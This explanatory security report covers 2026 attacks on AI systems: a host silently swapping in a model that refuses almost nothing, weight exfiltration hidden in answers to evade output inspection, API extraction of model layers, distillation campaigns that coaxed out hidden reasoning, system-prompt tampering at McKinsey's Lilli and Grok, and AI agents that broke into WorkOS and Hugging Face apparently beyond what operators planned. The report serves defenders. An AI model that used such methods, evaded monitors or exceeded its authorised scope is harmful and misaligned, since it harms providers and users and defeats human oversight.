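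Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports tests of the original model and its replacement. On three sets of prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, the original refused 600 out of 653 and the replacement refused 3. The replacement did as well as the original on two tests of ability, so a customer who used it for ordinary work would probably not have noticed the change. A business that relied on the model to refuse dangerous questions from the public would have lost that protection, and Prime Intellect advised such customers to review their outputs.

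The company found no sign that the intruder had recorded prompts or answers, taken keys, or reached any other cluster. Its notice does not explain how the intruder got in or what they wanted. It does say that they ran a proxy, so one guess is that they were reselling stolen model access and wanted a model that refuses nothing.

The altered copy was already public, so the intruder did not need to steal or modify any weights. The host could have caught the change by regularly comparing a digital fingerprint of the files in use with that of the approved ones, or by sending the model a few requests it should refuse.

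In the real attacks on model hosts in 2026, no intruder is known to have stolen a complete private model from another customer. The intruders at Fireworks took incomplete models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder in July reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

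Large models are big files, which gives defenders some time. If a model has P parameters of b bytes each, and the connection carries r bits per second, copying takes

t = 8 × P × b / r seconds.

A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for a server, takes about 19 minutes. A 200-megabyte adapter takes 1.6 seconds. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. A private model of that size, at 2 bytes per parameter, would take almost two and a half hours to copy at the same speed.

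A host can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast its servers send data out. Text responses use very little outgoing bandwidth, so a strict limit need not affect customers.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 13 days |
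| The same model, compressed to a sixteenth | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 2 hours | 19 hours |
| 552 billion parameters | 1,104 GB | 2 hours 27 minutes | 10 days | 102 days |

A limit gives the host days instead of minutes to notice the theft, but doesn't prevent it. For adapters, it achieves almost nothing. Hosts also have the problem that their customers, unlike those of a company serving only its own model, have good reasons to download large files, such as the models they have just trained.

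The limit also has to cover wherever the weights are stored. In Unit 42's upload attack, the malicious model sent out only a tiny token. A thief could then use the token to download weights from Google's storage service, where the model server's limit wouldn't apply. It would help more to stop the model's container from contacting any outside address, or to make the storage service refuse tokens from unknown addresses, as Salesforce did for Okta.

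#### Compressed weights

Thieves can also make the file smaller. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they stop at about a quarter of the original size because the model still has to work well and quickly. A thief can compress much further, then repair the damage with some extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested how far a model can be compressed this way.

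They assume a difficult case, in which the attacker controls the model server but the provider limits and inspects everything that leaves it. The attacker has to hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers to fake accounts. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

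Brown and colleagues assume that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. Stealing a model that size through 200,000 fake accounts, with a tenth of each answer available, would take about 6,000 days if the accounts received only text. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts that to 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, compression cuts the time from 118 days to less than 4. Assuming a 0.1% chance of detection per day, compression raises the attacker's chance of success with text alone from about one in 400 to more than four in five. This result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a busier attacker might be easier to catch.

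The evidence on compression is strongest for a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9% after compression described as sixteenfold, though the paper's figures put it closer to fourteenfold. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about tenfold compression, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues expect the largest models to compress best because the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model changed little under heavy compression, but they did not test how well that model still answered questions. Defenders should still plan for the weights to be compressed into a much smaller file than the one on disk.

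Images make the theft faster because they give the attacker more data to hide the weights in. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the weights on servers that send out only text, and producing images and video on other machines. They also tested a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of the model was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The owner also needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, and may never obtain them if the thief keeps the model private.

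## Copying a model by querying its API

A thief who can't reach a model's stored weights can still send the model questions and learn from the answers. Any customer or anyone with a stolen API key can do this. The thief can use the answers to work out the model's weights (exact extraction) or to train another model to respond similarly (imitation). In 2024 researchers used exact extraction to recover a small part of two OpenAI models. The campaigns that American AI companies reported in 2026 relied on imitation, and the largest involved more than 150 million exchanges.

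### What each method gives the thief

A thief who recovered every parameter of a model could run an exact copy in private and search it for weaknesses. The copy would answer every question as the original does, including questions the thief never asked the original. Nobody is known to have recovered every parameter of a large language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain that the methods for recovering whole networks work only on small, simple ones. Some of these methods change the input very slightly and measure how the output changes, which is impractical with text because it is made of whole tokens that can't be changed slightly.

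An attacker can imitate a model without knowing anything about its internals. *Stealing AI Models Through the API*, by the security company Praetorian, demonstrates this on a small model that sorts pictures of clothing into types. Praetorian sent it 1,000 pictures, recorded the probabilities it returned, and trained a simpler model on them. The copy gave the same answer as the original on 80.8% of pictures. It was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 91% for the original. A large language model has far more behaviour to copy, so these figures don't show what copying one would cost.

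An imitator has to supply a model to train and the computing power to train it. The copy learns mainly the behavior that the imitator's queries elicit from the original model. If the queries include no dangerous requests, the copy may never learn to refuse them, and the imitator may not want it to.

### Recovering one layer from the scores

Carlini and colleagues exploited the last step of a language model's calculation. To choose the next token, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which has V tokens. Just before that, it has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer, W, is a table with one row of h numbers for each token. The model multiplies each row by the hidden state g, number by number, and adds up the results:

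scores = W × g

The hidden dimension, h, is usually much smaller than V. In one version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, h is 4,096 and V is 32,000. Each answer therefore contains 32,000 scores that depend on only 4,096 numbers.

A toy model with four words and a hidden dimension of two shows why this matters.

| Word | Row in W | Prompt A, g = (2, 1) | Prompt B, g = (1, 3) | Prompt C, g = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
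| sofa | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| chair | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| table | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| lamp | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The attacker sees only the scores, not W or g. But every score for prompt C is twice the score for A minus the score for B. The scores for any further prompt would also be some mixture of the scores for A and B, so the attacker can conclude that h is 2.

In a real model, rounding errors make these relationships only approximate. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of the table of scores, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction. The toy table's singular values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. A table built from enough of a real model's answers has about h large singular values, followed by a sudden drop to tiny ones. The same calculation recovers the final layer, but only up to an unknown h × h matrix. A different final layer,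 with hidden states adjusted to match, would produce exactly the same scores, so more queries can't reveal which one the model uses.

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time to bring them into the top five, compared them with a fifth token that stayed there, and subtracted the amount they had added. They repeated this until they had rebuilt as much of the list as they needed.

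OpenAI gave them permission to test five models and confirmed that they had found the right dimensions.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost to find it | Cost to recover the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

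Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of ada and babbage for $16 in total. But the final layer is a small part of a model, about 2% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and about 0.4% in the 65-billion version. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer, and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper proposes, among other measures, refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It leaves open whether such attacks are a bigger threat than imitation, which has been the bigger problem so far.

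### The distillation campaigns

AI companies call this kind of imitation "distillation" and routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a competitor's model in training. The competitor's model can write new training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from existing data, or grade the new model's answers. The reasoning is especially valuable, so many American companies hide it from users.

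On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic matched network addresses and details of the requests to the companies, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

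OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI told US lawmakers DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models. According to CNAS, Google described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not name who was behind it.

The campaigns then grew. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described activity by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

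| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's average, but several times the total Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February.

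Much of this traffic was aimed at Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's API gives customers a reference to the reasoning in place of the full text, so that Claude can pick up where it left off. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that started in early July and targeted the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

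#### How much the copying helped

US agencies supported the companies' accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies, including StepFun, which was not among Anthropic's seven. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' AI development and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

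The agencies may have secret evidence, but public evidence isn't enough to determine how much the companies depended on distillation. Parts of the advisory are also careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

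A proper test of how much distillation helped would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders don't have the models or the data, and that the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues that competitive, technically skilled companies wouldn't have kept distilling if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helped, but it doesn't show how much.

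CNAS also overstates what the February figures imply. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that, even divided among the three companies, this would be orders of magnitude more than the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to fine-tune R1. But DeepSeek had only about 1% of the exchanges. At the same average number of tokens per exchange, its share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 fine-tuning data.

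### What stolen keys add

Attackers can use lateral movement to get API keys for distillation, though distillation itself isn't lateral movement because it takes nothing from the provider's storage. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly went through resellers known as transfer stations. According to Anthropic, these resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A key copied from a company's AI gateway could end up with one of these resellers, and the company would then be paying for a small part of someone else's training data.

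Pooling API keys also spreads queries across many accounts. One network in the February campaigns ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

Any stolen key hides the identity of the person using it, and a stolen cloud key can also hide the queries from the model's developer. When someone uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with model developers. CNAS notes that Anthropic may see little or nothing of a distillation campaign run this way. The thieves who tested stolen AWS keys on Bedrock may only have wanted cheap access to resell, but a distiller could have been among their customers. CNAS also lists LiteLLM, which a victim may use too, among the tools that a distiller can use to split requests between providers.

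These routes also exposed some customers' secrets. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling those customers. Moonshot presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One engineer's requests contained working credentials from several major Chinese companies, and another set of requests included credentials for a Russian government database. Resellers often save the exchanges they forward, so companies the customers had never heard of may now have those credentials.

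### Is distillation theft?

DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, writing in its Nature paper on R1 that it had not intentionally trained on text from OpenAI's models, though web pages it had collected contained some. That could explain traces of OpenAI's style in R1, but not the thousands of accounts that Anthropic reported in 2026. China's government has objected mainly to American countermeasures. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the government threatened countermeasures of its own if the US tried to constrain Chinese models. Some Chinese researchers have criticized their own industry. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

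The case for calling it theft starts with how the companies got access. They broke Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions, and the resellers they used relied on false identities and stolen payment details. CNAS thinks some of this may be wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under US law. The American companies also argue that they spent huge sums developing abilities that a competitor can now copy for much less. On safety, they argue that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

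Distillation is a standard technique, and Fortune (2026) covered the dispute over which uses go beyond standard practice. A customer who pays for an answer can normally keep it and learn from it. US copyright law protects only work with a human author, so an AI company has a weak claim to own text that its model wrote by itself. Its stronger claim is that the customer agreed not to use the text to build a competing model.

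Critics also point out that the American companies trained their models on other people's books, articles and code, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A Chinese company could cite that ruling to defend training on Claude's answers, though the part about pirated copies suggests that how the company obtained the answers would still matter.

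Using stolen keys and cards can fairly be called theft. The word fits less well when a paying customer breaks the terms of service, which looks more like a breach of contract. The contract argument is weaker against a company that only buys transcripts from a reseller, because it may never have agreed to the model provider's terms. SenseTime bought such transcripts, though it also used Claude directly.

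#### Enforcement so far

In April 2026 the White House promised to help American companies defend themselves against distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill and the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to send controlled technology to companies on that list.

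The government had already come close to doing this. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had approved adding DeepSeek to the blacklist, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with China. On 24 November the government did add an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the reason as suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not distillation.

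Listing a company might not cut off its access to American models because, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answers from an API as a controlled export. Restrictions on computing power may have more effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access.

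### Rate limits, account checks and watermarks

A rate limit restricts how much one account can ask, so a distiller responds by using more accounts. The number needed is

A = Q / (L × D),

where Q is the number of exchanges wanted, L the daily limit per account and D the number of days. With a limit of 100 a day, collecting 16 million exchanges in 90 days takes about 1,800 accounts. Anthropic counted 24,000 in February.

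Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A strict rate limit on each account would have slowed it, but would also have slowed some honest customers running coding agents. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. No limit that ordinary customers would accept could stop that. Rate limits are more useful for protecting a small, specialised model, which an attacker may be able to imitate with a few thousand queries. They also limit the damage from any one stolen key.

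Account checks make fake accounts more expensive. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. But when it banned accounts in the February campaigns, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Stolen keys are even harder to screen out because they belong to customers who already passed the checks. If the provider notices the abuse, it may block the victim's account.

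A reseller can disguise the account, the network address and the pattern of use, but the prompt itself has to reach the model. Providers therefore use programs called classifiers to look for prompts typical of distillation. This can lead the distiller to choose an easier target. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of the model's safeguards, then moved to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model. Providers could detect more distillation by comparing what they see, but CNAS reports that uncertainty about competition and privacy law slows this cooperation.

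Providers can also reveal less, as OpenAI and Google did in 2024. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation to trick it into revealing its full reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that these changes cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure measures the number of reasoning tokens extracted. This is the best result any provider has published, but it can't include extraction that Anthropic failed to detect. A distiller can still train on Claude's final answers or have Claude grade another model's work.

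The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. If a provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

Watermarks are meant to show afterwards that someone copied a model. In a common design, the provider secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes its model slightly more likely to produce green ones. If half the tokens are green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and it would contain 130 or more by chance less than once in 50,000 times. A model trained on enough watermarked text may also produce green tokens more often, which the provider can test for.

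*SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of watermarks and concluded that they were not ready for real services, mainly because they made the models' output worse. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark, and an attacker who studies enough marked text can sometimes forge one. Watermarks are also of little use when the distiller takes only grades from the model, since a grade contains almost no text to mark. OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT but decided not to use it, partly because of feedback that people might use the service less.

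## McKinsey's Lilli: write access to the instructions of a chatbot

An attacker who can write to the systems around a model can change its answers to users without changing its weights. In February 2026 CodeWall, a security firm with one employee, found a flaw in Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall said the flaw gave access to the database that held Lilli's conversations and system prompts, and would have let an attacker rewrite the prompts. McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours, and nobody claims that anyone changed a prompt.

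### Four things an attacker can edit

A company can change how its chatbot behaves in seconds, without retraining the model. So can an attacker who reaches the same settings. At the furniture shop, the changes might look like this:

| What the attacker edits | Example | Which answers change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new line tells the chatbot that customers can't return sale items | Any answer about returns |
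| Retrieved documents | The returns policy in the document store now allows 3 days, not 30 | Answers that draw on that document |
| Tool settings | The chatbot sends its order lookups to the attacker's server | Answers about orders |
| Choice of model | The gateway sends questions to a weaker model, or one that refuses less | All of them |

The intruder at Prime Intellect achieved the last effect by replacing the model at the host. The other three changes do not alter the model, so testing the model by itself would not detect them.

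### How CodeWall's agent got in

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month at a firm of over 43,000 people. Lilli searches McKinsey's own research for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from the best ones.

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had asked a model to suggest prominent organisations with public rules for security researchers, and it suggested McKinsey. His AI agent then took two hours and $20 worth of tokens. CodeWall describes the attack as follows:

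1. The agent found the documentation for Lilli's API on the open internet. It listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication.
2. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database. The application did this by writing an instruction in SQL, a language for databases, using text from the user's request.
3. The application handled the values in a request safely but copied the field names straight into the instruction. (If a request contains "search: sofas", the field name is "search" and the value is "sofas".) A caller could therefore put SQL of their own in a field name, and the database would run it. This is called SQL injection.
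4. The database's error messages repeated the field names, which gave the flaw away. Over fifteen attempts, the agent used the errors to work out how to get data back.
5. The agent combined this with broken object-level authorisation to read individual employees' search histories.

SQL injection is one of the oldest types of flaw in web software. Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the one in Lilli, which had been running for over two years, and that a popular scanner he tried missed it too. Most such tools test the values and ignore the field names.

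An anonymous commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the disclosure, *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, seemed to have inside knowledge of Lilli and said that staff once had to use McKinsey's VPN to reach it. If that's right, the open endpoints may have been a tolerable shortcut when someone wrote them, and may have become dangerous only when McKinsey put Lilli on the internet.

### What the agent read, and what it could have read or changed

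CodeWall's figures mostly describe what the agent could reach.

| Data | What the agent read, by CodeWall's account | What it could have read | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Not stated | 46.5 million messages | Not stated |
| Files | A list of 728,000 file names | The files themselves, if the download addresses worked | Not stated |
| Search histories | Those of some employees | Probably everyone's | Not stated |
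| Documents for retrieval | Storage locations and file details | 3.68 million passages | Not stated |
| System prompts and model settings | At least some | 95 configurations for 12 types of model | The system prompts |

The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) says the flaw was probably real, but that CodeWall blurs the difference between data it could reach, data it opened and data it copied. A query can count the 46.5 million rows in a table without returning any of them, so the agent may have read very few chats. CodeWall published no screenshots or queries that would settle this, but says it limited its access to what it needed to confirm the flaws.

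Whether the files were exposed is disputed. CodeWall says the database held a direct download address for each one. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* cites a person close to McKinsey who said the files were in separate storage and "never at risk". They could both be right, since an address is useless without a credential if the storage service requires one.

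Later accounts overstated CodeWall's claims. *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (DHInsights, 2026) says the agent "accessed" all the messages and files. A security director quoted by The Stack described the 95 configurations as "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall never gives a number of writable prompts. It lists the configurations among things the agent found beyond the database, then says the system prompts were in the database. The agent may have found the same settings in two places, but CodeWall doesn't say whether it did.

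The claim of write access is the most worrying and has the least support. CodeWall says that one request could have rewritten a prompt, but doesn't report trying it, even on a harmless row. The flaw was in an instruction that adds rows. Changing existing rows would normally require the database to accept a second instruction in the same request, and the application's database account to have permission to edit prompts. Many applications meet both conditions, but only McKinsey and perhaps CodeWall know whether Lilli did.

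McKinsey (2026) responded that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't cover employees' accounts, their search histories or the system prompts, or rule out that an attacker could have changed something. It is consistent with an agent having read some employee records and counted the rest. The finding also depends on how much Lilli's logs recorded over two years, which McKinsey hasn't disclosed.

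There are reasons to be wary of CodeWall too. It sells this kind of testing, and in October it launched commercially with $4 million, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*. Price acknowledged on Hacker News that a language model had written most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. But he told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had read and amended the post before publication. If so, the figures stayed in after McKinsey had a chance to object to them.

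The commentary also questions whether CodeWall had permission. McKinsey has a public policy for people who report security flaws, which Price regards as explicit authorisation, but nobody has confirmed that it covered Lilli's live database. CodeWall published nine days after finding the flaw, which left McKinsey little time to check whether anyone had used it before.

### One changed number

Suppose a consulting firm's assistant has this line in its system prompt: "Unless the user gives a discount rate, use 10%." The discount rate is how much less a dollar is worth for each year one waits for it. An attacker changes the 10% to 7%.

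A consultant then asks whether a client should spend $100 million on a factory that will earn $12 million a year for 15 years. At a discount rate of r, those earnings are worth, in millions of dollars today,

V = 12 × (1 − (1 + r)^−15) / r.

At 10% they are worth $91.3 million, so the factory loses money and the assistant advises against it. At 7% they are worth $109.3 million, and the assistant recommends building it.

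Both rates are common in business, so a consultant who sees 7% in a calculation may not question it. The application attaches the system prompt to every conversation, so the change affects every user. At Lilli's volume, users would send about 37,000 prompts in 53 hours, the time the replaced model at Prime Intellect stayed up. Most of those prompts would not involve discount rates, and a careful consultant would choose the rate herself. But the errors would all lean in the same direction, so two colleagues who used the assistant to check each other's work would find no discrepancy.

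### Checking prompts and documents

If the line about the discount rate were in the program's code, a programmer would have to propose any change to it, a colleague would normally read the change, and the code repository would keep both versions. None of this happens when the line is a row in a database. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that anyone who can write to the database can then change the model's behaviour without releasing any code.

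File checks also miss it, because the program files haven't changed and their fingerprints still match. The database's files have changed, but they change whenever someone sends a message, so a new fingerprint there doesn't indicate tampering.

CodeWall goes further and says a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". The commentary calls this too absolute, since databases can log every change and some companies keep old versions of their settings. Even so, the log would show the application's own account making the edit, which would look routine if staff normally edit prompts through the application.

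Bastion's *McKinsey's AI Platform Got Hacked* recommends moving system prompts out of the application's database into a separate store that only a few administrators can write to, keeping every version, and sending an alert when a prompt changes. With Lilli, the separate store alone would have prevented the SQL injection from changing the prompts, provided the application's account could only read them.

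Bastion also suggests fingerprinting each prompt and checking it whenever the application loads it. This works only if the attacker can't replace the stored fingerprint along with the prompt. A digital signature avoids that problem. An administrator signs the approved prompt with a private key that never reaches the application. The application has a public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Changing 10 to 7 would make the signature invalid. An attacker could still put back an old prompt with its old signature, so the application should also check the version and refuse to run if either check fails.

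Retrieved documents are harder to protect than system prompts. A company has few system prompts and can have someone approve each one, but it can't do that for millions of passages by many authors. It can instead fingerprint each passage when it enters the store and check the fingerprint on retrieval. That would catch a later edit but not a false document added through the normal route. The check also has to cover the labels that guide the search. D'Angelo notes that editing those labels can change what the system retrieves, so an attacker could hide an accurate document without changing its text.

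A company can also test the assistant's answers. If a program sent the assistant a question about the factory every hour, with no discount rate in the question, the answer would flip soon after the attack. Such tests catch changes to prompts, documents and models, but only if the changes affect answers on subjects that someone thought to test.

### Has anyone done this for real?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an outsider changing a deployed model's system prompt or retrieved documents. In the clearest case of an unauthorised change, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in May 2025 (Newsday, 2025). Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games.

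xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. By its own account, quoted by VentureBeat, the change circumvented that process. A review is of little use if someone can edit the live prompt without it. xAI has since published Grok's prompts so that outsiders can inspect them, which helps only if the published prompt is the one in use.

Users noticed within a day because the change was clumsy. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok at the time, thought whoever made the change had meant the topic to come up less often. An edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

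In July 2025, an outsider carried out a similar attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant. AWS (2025) reports that the attacker used an access token to add malicious code to the assistant's public source code, and Amazon shipped it in a release. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the code contained a prompt for wiping data and that the hacker wanted to warn users about poor security. A syntax error kept the code from running. Like the tampered Claude Code extension at Cursor, this attack changed software that users install rather than a prompt on a central server.

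Some businesses try to influence assistants one user at a time. Microsoft (2026) found over 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When someone clicks the button, the prompt tells that person's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These are attempts to bias advice, but the count doesn't measure how often assistants followed them.

Researchers keep showing that larger changes are possible. The security firm SRLabs tested an AI application and found that anyone could read its system prompt and its administrator's password without logging in. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) covers an attack through the hardware that models run on.

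The evidence for theft is far stronger. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and three more added by 3 November. It links the attacks to LLMjacking. Cursor, Uber, Notion and Cloudflare have all confirmed that attackers took their data.

Attackers may prefer stealing to changing a chatbot's answers. In the RAGFlow case that Gund and Maniath investigated, the attackers were well placed to change the program's answers but used their access to collect provider keys. A stolen key is easy to sell, whereas to profit from bad advice, an attacker must know who will act on it and how.

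But theft is also easier to notice than subtly wrong advice. A stolen key can produce a huge bill, and stolen files may turn up for sale. Subtly wrong advice looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, and a consultant who caught the 7% would probably just correct it.

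## WorkOS and Hugging Face: break-ins by AI agents

CodeWall deliberately sent its agent to attack McKinsey, but in two other break-ins in 2026, AI agents got into companies that their operators apparently had not planned to attack. One agent copied sales and support records from WorkOS, which sells login software to other businesses. A group of agents running on OpenAI models under test moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. Both companies noticed the intrusion before they learned that it came from an experiment.

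### What an agent changes for the attacker

Lateral movement is mostly a series of small, dull tasks. The intruder finds an endpoint, sends it a request, reads the reply and decides what to try next. If the reply contains a key, the intruder has to work out what it gives access to. Ordinary scanning software is fast, but it mostly sends requests from a fixed list and looks for known patterns in the replies.

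Suppose the furniture shop has a forgotten endpoint that returns the error "customer number missing". A scanner may well move on. A person would understand the message and add a number, but might have hundreds of other endpoints to check. An agent can also understand the message, but it responds within seconds and can run alongside many other agents. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists the resulting signs: fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found credentials.

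Alger (2026) reports an early example that the security firm Sysdig investigated. An agent broke into a notebook, a tool for writing and running code, and took AWS credentials from it. It used those credentials to find a login key in the victim's secret store, then used the key to reach a database and copy its contents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* cites Google's researchers on another case, in which attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

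Agents also cost less than skilled people, and an attacker with a stolen model key doesn't pay for the tokens. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes attackers using stolen model access to find more credentials, which is one reason agents look for the keys in AI gateways.

### ARTEX

The best-known tool for running such agents is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with ordinary security tools and add the systems and flaws they find to a shared graph. This graph may give an attacker a better map of a company's systems than the company has.

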